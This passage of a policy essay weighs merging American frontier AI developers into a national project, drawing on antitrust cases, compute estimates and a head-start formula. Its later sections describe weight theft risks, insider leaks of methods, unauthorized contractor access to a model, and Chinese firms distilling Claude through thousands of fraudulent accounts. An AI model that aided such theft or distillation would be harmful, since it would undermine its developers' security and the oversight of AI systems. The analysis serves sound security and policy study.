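The Xerox case should worry supporters of antitrust action most. ITIF and the R Street Institute use it as a warning about today's technology firms. In 1972, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Xerox of monopolizing copiers that print on ordinary paper, the company had about 95% of the American market. It held more than 2,000 patents and refused to license them to competitors. In the 1975 settlement, it agreed to license all its copier patents, including those held abroad, to any company that asked. Each company got its first three licenses free, and royalties on the rest couldn't exceed 1.5% of its revenue.

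Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, compared technologies by the share of their patents that Xerox had to license. Other companies' patenting grew faster after 1975 in technologies where that share was larger. The total effect was about 160 extra patents a year, while Xerox's own patenting fell by 16 to 30 a year. Almost all of the increase came from Japanese companies. The effect on American companies was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

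The Japanese companies that gained were established firms that already knew copier technology. They used the licenses to make small, cheap desktop machines, which Xerox had largely ignored. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026) suggests that the remedy worked because patents were the main obstacle in copiers, while Bell's free patents had done nothing for telephone equipment because Bell's competitors faced other obstacles.

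ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025) says Xerox's market share fell to less than 14% within four years of the settlement. Mamrak cites a fall in its share of new copier placements from nearly 100% in 1972 to less than 20% in 1977. Some of that fall may have come before the settlement, because IBM and Litton had already started selling competing machines. Xerox argued in a later lawsuit, *Van Dyk Research Corp. v. Xerox Corp* (US District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1979), that new companies had flooded the market, but it had good reason to stress this because it was denying that it had ever been a monopolist. American customers benefited in any case, as copier prices fell by more than 30% between 1972 and 1977.

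ITIF is right about who gained, and it adds that Japan was at least an ally. Like the Japanese copier makers, Chinese AI developers are experienced, close behind, and good at making cheaper products. An order that gave every applicant a leading developer's methods could help them more than it helped any American start-up. But the Xerox case shows the danger of compulsory licensing and is little guide to break-ups, since the FTC did not break up the company. A court could also exclude Chinese companies from an AI order, although it would be harder to stop the information from leaking.

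### The defense mergers

The main evidence on concentration comes from the defense industry. After the Cold War, the Pentagon encouraged contractors to merge because its shrinking budget couldn't keep them all in business. The number of large prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon, fell from 51 in 1990 to five in 2015, according to Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022). The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

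By 2022 the Pentagon regretted the consolidation of the defense industry. Its *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) warns that further consolidation could have serious consequences for national security. According to the report's counts, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022), the number of suppliers fell over about three decades from 13 to three for tactical missiles, from eight to three for fixed-wing aircraft, and from eight to four for satellites.

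These counts of companies don't show what weapons would have cost, or how good they would have been, without the mergers. As Selinger (2022) notes, the report acknowledges that consolidation sometimes improved efficiency, quality or costs. Keeping 13 missile makers in business on a smaller budget would have been expensive, and some would probably have failed.

The report's figures on competitive bidding are also hard to interpret. Defense Daily gives the competition rate as 58.3% in 2014, 50.1% in 2020 and 52% in 2021, but the rate is around 90% when measured by the number of contract actions. Most of the mergers were over long before 2014, so something else may explain the later decline.

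Sitaraman illustrates the Pentagon's dependence on certain suppliers with the case of L3, a contractor that admitted in 2015 that it had knowingly supplied defective weapon sights to American forces. It continued to win lucrative contracts, partly because the Pentagon had few alternatives for some of L3's products.

The Pentagon is almost the only customer for American missiles, and its demand was falling. AI developers have millions of customers and rising demand, so they don't need to merge to survive. If they merged anyway, the Pentagon would be in a position similar to the one it now regrets, except that it would be a small customer of a very large company.

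### A second weapons laboratory

The government has also created competition inside a national project. In 1952 it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, in Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos, which had designed the first atomic bombs. The physicist Edward Teller had pushed for it because he thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly.

The first results didn't support him. Los Alamos tested a full-scale hydrogen device only weeks after Livermore opened, and Livermore's first tests in 1953 were embarrassing failures, one of which left part of its test tower standing. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for both laboratories, kept supporting Livermore, whose designers later in the decade produced a warhead small enough for the Polaris submarine missile.

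Supporters of the second laboratory can cite its warhead for the Polaris missile, and skeptics can answer that Los Alamos might have designed a similar one with the same money. No one can know what Los Alamos would have produced alone, and the Soviet Union doesn't offer a useful comparison because it opened its own second weapons laboratory in 1955.

Livermore's history weakens one objection to a single national AI project, that its leaders would close any team whose approach disappointed them. The Atomic Energy Commission let Livermore, the rival to Los Alamos, fail publicly and try again. But the commission funded both laboratories, and both worked on the same kind of product, so they had less room to disagree than five private developers do.

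### Why the cases are hard to use

Very few American monopolists have been broken up. Watzinger and Schnitzer count AT&T as the only one in the past century broken up under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main law against monopolies. They check their result against the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil and find a similar increase, about 15%, in oil-related patents. Because early patent records are incomplete, they identified oil-related technologies by looking for the word "oil" in patents from the 1930s. This makes the support weaker than it looks, since the method may favor technologies in which oil companies became more active after the break-up.

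Watzinger and Schnitzer used other companies' patents to estimate how many Bell would have filed if it had stayed whole, and IBM made up 49% of that comparison. But the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the same day that it announced the AT&T settlement. If IBM then became bolder and patented more, the estimate exaggerates Bell's loss.

A similar problem affects the 19% gain. If engineers moved into telecommunications from neighboring technologies, the comparison group shrank while telecommunications grew, and the national gain was smaller than the difference between the two. Other changes in the early 1980s, including changes to the rules on software patents and data services, may also explain part of the increase. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, the increase was still 16%.

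Fixed costs are a bigger obstacle to applying any of this to AI. A new company could make telephones without building a telephone network, and a copier maker could start with a small desktop machine, but a new frontier developer needs billions of dollars of compute before it has a competitive product. In this respect AI is more like shipbuilding. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* notes that a yard able to build submarines costs billions, which keeps new competitors out. The evidence is worst for the defense industry, however, and the careful studies cover industries that were much cheaper to enter.

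### What survives

Even so, the cases show that harm to a leading company's laboratory is not the same as harm to the country. Bell filed fewer patents after 1984, but American inventors as a whole filed more. An estimate of how far a break-up would set DeepMind back is therefore incomplete unless it also counts the break-up's effect on other American developers.

More innovation does not necessarily give a country a larger lead. Sitaraman's case for competition is mostly about how much gets invented, while ITIF's argument is mostly about who profits. Both could have been right about the AT&T break-up. In a contest with China, who profits matters more, and the patent studies give ITIF's argument some support.

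Who is likely to enter the market seems to matter a great deal. About 63% of the extra American patents after the AT&T break-up came from companies that had patented before, and in copiers the gains went to experienced Japanese firms. Before a court broke up or opened up an AI company, it would help to list who could take advantage within a year or two. Today the list would include several American developers with plenty of compute and Chinese developers with much less. That puts the United States in a better position than it had in copiers, as long as the chip advantage lasts and the remedy doesn't give technology to everyone.

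The defense mergers are another reason for caution about concentration, whether or not they saved money, because they were much easier to carry out than to reverse. The Pentagon decided that it wanted more competitors about three decades after the consolidation began, and by then a new one would have needed factories, security clearances and years of experience with military contracts. A government that merged the AI developers and later changed its mind would face a similar problem, because new competitors would need data centers.

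## Would pooling chips and researchers speed up progress?

Merging the American AI developers would put their existing chips and researchers under one management without adding any. That management could train larger models, stop teams from repeating each other's work and give everyone the best methods. The effect of pooling chips is the easiest to estimate, because outsiders can at least count chips roughly.

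### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated without government help. The five American hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, or around 5 million H100 equivalents.

Much of this compute serves other companies or has nothing to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI therefore made a separate estimate of what each developer used for research, training and serving customers:

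| Developer | H100 equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed how much electric power it had, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate how many chips it had. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic's capacity, though the size of Anthropic's known data centers is consistent with the memo. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between the laboratories and other work, such as selecting ads.

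Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone, and merging them would give the government roughly that much. This is less than 40% of the compute running worldwide at the time, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at about 16 million H100 equivalents. The government could get more by taking all of the hyperscalers' chips, about 14 million H100 equivalents including some not yet installed, but that would take them away from cloud customers and from the systems that run Instagram feeds.

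The chips also aren't interchangeable. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, Google has its own TPUs, and about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Engineers have to adapt training software to each type. Anthropic uses all three, so this can be done, but a merged project would start with several groups of different chips spread across many places rather than a single computer.

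Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own roughly 5% of the world's AI compute. That estimate excludes smuggled chips and capacity that the companies rent in other countries. American rules generally allow such renting.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled part in two ways. The first counts the chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains according to indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and scales up that total to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by the amount each sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because Epoch AI thinks investigators and reporters could have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling.

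Adding 660,000 to the roughly 1.2 million that China bought legally or made itself gives about 1.9 million, divided among many companies. OpenAI, the largest American developer, used 1.7 million alone, almost as much compute as all of China had. China won't close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. American export decisions could matter more than China's own production.

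### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated for Epoch AI how large a model a national project could train by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would gather the private companies' compute and have enough money and political support. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Money.** At the peak of the Apollo program, NASA received 0.8% of GDP, equal to about $244 billion today and twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. Spending that much every year for three years would buy enough chips to perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations in a 100-day training run.
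2. **Chips.** As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and found that the United States would have about 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027 anyway. At 40% of their rated speed, these could perform nearly 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.
3. **Power.** They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Gas plants already planned for 2027 would supply 8.8 gigawatts, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first.

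The resulting training run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, and would be about two years ahead of the trend. Berg and Ho attribute about one of those years to consolidation. Even if the project got no extra power, it would have four to five times as much compute as the largest single developer.

AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year worldwide, equal to about 3% of American GDP, so an Apollo-sized government budget would be only a quarter of what the industry already spends. Government money would matter more if private investors pulled back. That could happen, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

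Berg and Ho's estimate of the number of chips was also too low. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If the world total only doubled in 2026 and the American share stayed the same, the country would have about 29 million by the end of the year, a year earlier than Berg and Ho expected.

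Their power estimate is harder to defend. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.7 million H100 equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million would need about 29 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, but even if average efficiency doubled by the end of 2027, the project would need about 15 gigawatts, twice the estimate. Part of the difference may come from the assumption that chips run at 40% of their rated speed, because a chip at that speed still draws much more than 40% of its full power.

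This matters most if the project puts all its chips in one place. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data center in mid-2026 had about 700,000 H100 equivalents, and the record has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that pace, the largest site would have about 4 million by the end of 2027, far short of 27 million. The project could instead leave the chips where they are and train across many sites, which would solve most of the power problem but make training harder to coordinate.

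The gain from consolidation also looks slightly smaller than Berg and Ho thought. Merging the five developers would have given the project 3.5 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, rather than the four to five times they estimated.

Berg and Ho give other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan might lead the government to start a project, but it would also cut off many of the chips. Sudden extra demand could raise prices. Developers also have to work up to a huge training run through smaller ones, which take time however many chips are available. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, took more time and much more human effort to train than expected.

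### How long a head start would pooling give?

A rough formula turns extra compute into time. Suppose the leading developer's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows *g*-fold every year, and pooling multiplies it by *k* at once. Without pooling, the developer would have needed *t* years to grow that much, where *g*ᵗ = *k*. The head start is therefore:

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

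As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose *k* is 4.5, the middle of Berg and Ho's range, and compute grows fourfold a year. OpenAI's compute grew that fast in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds similar growth in Anthropic's spending. The head start would then be about 1.1 years, which agrees with Berg and Ho's estimate of about a year.

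But if algorithmic progress also makes training six times as efficient every year, effective compute grows 24-fold annually (4 × 6) and the head start falls to about half a year. The project still has 4.5 times as much compute as the leading developer would have had, but a developer improving this quickly would reach that level sooner.

Pooling might also slow algorithmic progress, for example because researchers leave or managers close promising teams. If the rate of progress fell from sixfold to threefold a year, the project's 4.5-fold advantage would halve every year and be gone after about 2.2 years (ln 4.5 / ln 2). After that, the project would be behind where the leading developer would have been on its own.

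| Illustrative case | Pooling gives 3.5 times the compute | Pooling gives 4.5 times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head start if only compute grows (fourfold a year) | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Head start if methods also improve sixfold a year | 0.4 years | 0.5 years |
| Time until the gain is gone if pooling slows methods from sixfold to fivefold | 6.9 years | 8.2 years |
| Same, from sixfold to fourfold | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |
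| Same, from sixfold to threefold | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |

A small loss of inventiveness would therefore take a long time to cancel the half-year gain, which is substantial when the competition is only months behind. Even a fairly large loss could be acceptable to someone who expects AI to become decisive within two years, but anyone who expects the contest to last decades should worry about a small one.

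By the same formula, with effective compute growing 24-fold a year, doubling research compute by taking chips away from customers would gain only about two and a half more months.

The gain from pooling could also shrink as the leading companies' share of the world's compute grows. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave a deliberately simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than everyone else, and reach about 80% within five years. If they split that evenly, merging would only double the compute available to either one, and the head start from merging would fall to less than three months.

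### What has driven recent progress

In the example, algorithmic progress matters more than chips, and the companies' own evidence mostly supports this. In an account of Anthropic's progress, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says that better methods have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

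This is surprisingly little compute. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the chips that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 30 hours. In practice, a training run uses only part of a company's chips and takes much longer, but Anthropic clearly didn't need a merger to find enough chips for these models. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be at least 2,000 times larger, and nothing in Anthropic's experience suggests that it would be the best use of a national project's chips.

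However, some of Anthropic's models may have been much larger. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that the company said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with better methods driving progress, because researchers need chips to find out which ones work.

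The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which puts many models on a single scale of ability, even if they were tested on different benchmarks, and uses it to estimate how quickly training became more efficient. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms. In the example above, better methods account for 56% of the growth in effective compute (ln 6 / ln 24), so the example may slightly understate their importance. The exact rate makes little difference to the head start, which would fall from 0.47 to 0.41 years if methods improved tenfold a year instead of sixfold.

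OpenAI's experience shows that extra chips can bring little improvement in models. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how poorly each model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

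OpenAI still improved its models during those years by other means. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan warns that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage at all.

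Some evidence supports larger runs. GPT-4.5, a much bigger model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly a year later. A bigger run can apparently reach a given pretraining loss about a year sooner, much as the formula predicts when only compute grows. But this is a single comparison that covers only the first stage of training.

Then, in early 2026, the loss began to fall much faster. Its annual drop rose from 0.022 to 0.156, about sevenfold, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Some of this acceleration could be measurement error, since OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

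If the acceleration is real, its cause matters a lot for a national project. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of research then produced results all at once, when the company had plenty of unused compute to apply them. The forum comment relies partly on what gw calls common knowledge, but it fits the data. If gw is right, more chips wouldn't have helped OpenAI much until it had solved its research problems.

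It also illustrates the risk of having only one laboratory making bets. OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic and probably more than anyone else, so its staff might well have led a merged project's pretraining, and their problems could have held back the whole country. A supporter of a merger could answer that someone from another laboratory might have solved the problem sooner by working alongside them, and OpenAI's loss data can't show whether that would have happened.

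### Larger experiments may find better methods

The formula treats chips and methods as separate, but they depend on each other. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but a very large one four times as efficient. A developer with few chips might test this method and discard it. A project with more chips would benefit more from it, so pooling could be worth more than the formula suggests.

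Some algorithmic improvements matter more at larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gained a larger advantage over the older LSTM as models grew. Developers also used the wrong balance between model size and training data until 2022, perhaps partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge. A larger project might have noticed it earlier.

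This is probably the best technical argument for pooling, but it is weaker now than it would have been in 2020 because each leading developer has enough compute to run very large experiments. The benefit depends on whether there are still important methods whose value shows only at a scale no single developer can yet reach. Nobody can know this before trying, and private developers are approaching that scale anyway as they add chips.

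Pooling researchers is likely to help less than pooling chips. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI tools made engineers 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress became only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is just part of the work and experiments still have to wait for chips. A merger that made engineers more productive would face the same limit, and a merger alone is unlikely to make them 1.6 times as fast.

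### Duplicated work and the cost of merging

Five developers must repeat some of each other's work. Each trains its own models from scratch and presumably tests ideas that another has already rejected. Because they keep their results secret, outsiders can't tell how much of the research is duplicated.

The companies' secrecy hints that pooling would speed up progress. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers." Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that OpenAI hesitated to publish even its loss figures, because they show competitors where it stands.

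So at least one developer believes it knows things that would help its rivals. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish goes further, saying the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). If he is right, a merged project could use Anthropic's methods on five times as many chips as Anthropic had, a gain that the head-start formula leaves out. However, a company about to sell its shares or its models has a strong incentive to overrate its methods.

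Some repeated work is useful, because two teams that try the same idea may carry it out differently, and one may succeed where the other gave up. A single project could keep several teams for this reason, but the more teams it kept, the less duplication it would eliminate.

There is even less evidence on bureaucracy. No one has merged five frontier developers, and the government's record with other kinds of software is only a loose guide to how it would run a laboratory. In the example, where methods improve sixfold a year, a merger that completely stopped algorithmic progress for ten months would cancel the gain from 4.5 times the compute. If pooling gave only 3.5 times the compute, a stop of about eight months would cancel the gain.

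A complete stop for that long is unlikely. But thousands of researchers would have to get security clearances, agree on which models to continue, and learn to use each other's chips and code, while some of them looked for other jobs. Losing half the normal progress for 17 to 20 months would have the same effect as that complete stop, and this seems quite possible in a merger this large.

The developers could also share some methods without merging, perhaps under the voluntary agreements that Frazier and Rozenshtein propose. This would avoid some duplicated work and most of the disruption of a merger. However, a developer that has to give its discoveries to rivals has less reason to pay for them. An agreement would probably work best for results that give nobody much of an advantage, such as failed experiments, which might still save a competitor from spending a month of compute on the same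 idea.

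## Would one project be safer from theft, and how would China answer it?

Pooling might put the leading American developer about half a year further ahead, but that would matter little if China can copy the results. American capability reaches Chinese developers in three ways. A spy or hacker can steal a model's weights. A developer's methods can leak through its staff, code and documents. A Chinese company with ordinary access to a model can also distill it by training its own model on the answers. A merger could help protect the weights, but it would do much less to prevent leaks and distillation.

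### How well the laboratories protect their weights

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on how to keep model weights from thieves, and defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees and other insiders |
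| SL4 | The leading state intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The few most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

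The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the laboratories at roughly SL3 in 2026, which means they could probably stop a criminal gang but not Chinese intelligence. This is an improvement on September 2024, when Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. Both judgments come from outsiders. Developers don't publish their security levels, as a speaker points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights.

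Even a rating of SL3 may overstate the laboratories' security. In April 2026, a group of unauthorized users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company released it to a few selected partners. Using a model differs from copying its weights, but a laboratory that can stop insiders should also be able to control a contractor's account.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, call all the frontier laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Their most alarming evidence comes from unnamed laboratory insiders, who told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher repeated a joke that their own employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab".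 The report also cites public cases, such as a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. Parts of it are blacked out, so readers can't check all the evidence for the claim.

The public cases show that China steals from American technology companies, but not that it has the weights of a frontier model. The insiders may know about thefts that no company has admitted, or they may only suspect them. One reason to doubt such thefts is that Chinese developers were still using thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude's answers in 2026, which a company with Claude's weights would hardly need to do. But Chinese intelligence might have stolen weights without sharing them. It seems likely that China has penetrated American AI companies in some way, but much less certain that it regularly steals their weights.

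### Fewer targets or a richer one

Hadshar and Davidson explain in their Forethought paper why a single project might be safer. Merging the developers would reduce the attack surface (everything an intruder could try to get into), because there would be fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. The project would also have more money for security than any one developer, and would probably get the government's best protection.

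If China made one serious attempt a year on each of five developers, and each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded in a given year would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single project with the same security that faced one attempt a year would have a 10% chance of losing its weights.

But a project that held the country's best models would be a more valuable target, so China would try harder. If better security halved each attempt's chance of success to 5%, China could bring the total risk back to 40% by doubling its overall effort to ten attempts a year. The example also assumes that every developer's model is worth stealing. A thief who wanted only the best one would ignore four of the five developers, so a merger would remove hardly any risk.

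Hadshar and Davidson add that the attacks might start earlier, before the project's defenses were ready. Some of the attack surface also grows with the number of people and buildings, so a project much larger than the five developers combined could be easier to get into. They expect a merger to do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

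A merger wouldn't immediately make data center equipment secure either. Gladstone AI warns that American data centers depend on Chinese-made components, some of which China could use for spying or sabotage. Replacing these suppliers would take years, and a national project that started before then would still depend on them.

The government could instead protect several developers. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, thinks private companies will spend too little on security if left alone. A developer bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its models, and Nevo, like Aschenbrenner, worries that careful developers would fall behind less careful rivals. A former OpenAI researcher was more critical in speaking to Gladstone AI, guessing that the company's leaders knew about the danger and expected a light punishment at most.

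In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He wants the government to build secure data centers and run them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars. Even five facilities at that price would cost less than the AI industry's capital spending in a single year, so money isn't a strong reason to merge. Several developers could also share one facility, though that would make it almost as valuable a target as a merged project.

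RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* found that proven technology is already enough to build very secure sites for running finished models. The sites' limited connections and fixed software might suit an intelligence agency that uses one model for months, but would be much less suitable for a research team that changes its code every day.

### Leaked methods

Methods are harder to protect than weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers, but a useful method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to methods, and the experts consulted for it considered human sources a serious threat at every level. Some employees give secrets away without meaning to, at conferences or over dinner.

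Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. If a Chinese developer obtained a year's worth of American methods, it could get about three times as much out of its chips, or six times at the faster rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. One very bad leak could therefore help China as much as the 3.5-fold gain in compute from a merger would help the United States.

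The main defense is compartmentalization, where researchers learn only what they need for their own work. Five rival companies already do this crudely by keeping secrets from each other. A spy at OpenAI learns OpenAI's methods, but probably not Anthropic's. In a merged project, a well-placed spy could learn the best methods of all five.

The project could divide its staff into compartments too, but stricter compartments would limit how much researchers learn from each other, and sharing methods is one of the main reasons to merge. But a merger would also stop rivals from hiring each other's staff, which now spreads methods around the industry. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

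Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protection against the most capable states would also require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on researchers' travel, remote work and communication. According to Gladstone AI, a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals. American security clearances generally require citizenship, so a secret project would lose many of these people, and some might take their knowledge back to China, as the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen did. He lost his American clearance in 1950 and later led China's missile program.

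### Distillation through ordinary access

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee about similar activity by DeepSeek employees.

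It is hard to know how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Anthropic thinks their progress depended in significant part on copying. It also argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, and uses this to defend the export controls it has long supported. But MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, less than 1% of the total. That seems too few to explain much of DeepSeek's progress, though DeepSeek may have taken far more from OpenAI.

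The practice has continued. In November, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026).

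A merger would help a little with detection, because one security team could see all the suspicious accounts. Competing companies can get much of this benefit by sharing information, and Anthropic says it already shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories and cloud providers.

Whether anyone can buy access matters much more. A national project that sold its best model to the public would have the same problem with distillation as Anthropic. Keeping the model secret would prevent distillation, but the project would lose the revenue from customers. A private developer can withhold one dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it can't withhold every model and stay in business.

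### Would Beijing centralize too?

Hadshar and Davidson worry that an American merger would prompt China to merge its own developers, perhaps faster and more efficiently. *AI 2027* (2025), a well-known and detailed fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes such a merger in China. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings its AI researchers together in mid-2026, sends most new chips to one enormous site, and steals the best American model in early 2027.

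But the order of events in *AI 2027* doesn't quite fit the worry. In the scenario, China centralizes while the American companies are still separate, because they are pulling ahead and China is short of chips. If the scenario is right about Beijing's motives, an American lead might be enough to make China centralize, whoever owns the American laboratories.

Beijing has so far preferred to steer its AI laboratories rather than take them over, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review. Chinese officials can already influence private developers through licensing, government contracts and the allocation of compute. Seizing a laboratory would therefore give them little extra control, and it would risk driving away the engineers and slowing the laboratory's work.

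The Cairo Review lists several developments that could change this, including a war over Taiwan and a laboratory resisting official guidance. Perhaps the most important is evidence that the United States had crossed a dangerous capability threshold while China still relied on private firms with other priorities. Even then, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing and more control over chips. An American national project might speed up these steps if it produced such a breakthrough, but merely announcing the project seems less likely to do so.

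If China did merge its developers, the American advantage in compute might shrink. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had 4.6 times as much compute as the largest Chinese developer, assuming that developer had a fifth of China's total. An American national project would have had 3.2 times as much as a Chinese one. Mergers on both sides would increase the American advantage only if the largest Chinese developer had more than about 29% of China's compute. In practice, Beijing couldn't collect every chip, which would help the United States somewhat.

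### Would China try to stop the project?

China could also try to slow the Americans down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. They expect each to sabotage the other's project first, starting with covert action and moving to open attacks on data centers if that failed. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. For this reason they warn against an American Manhattan Project for AI, which China would notice and have strong reason to stop.

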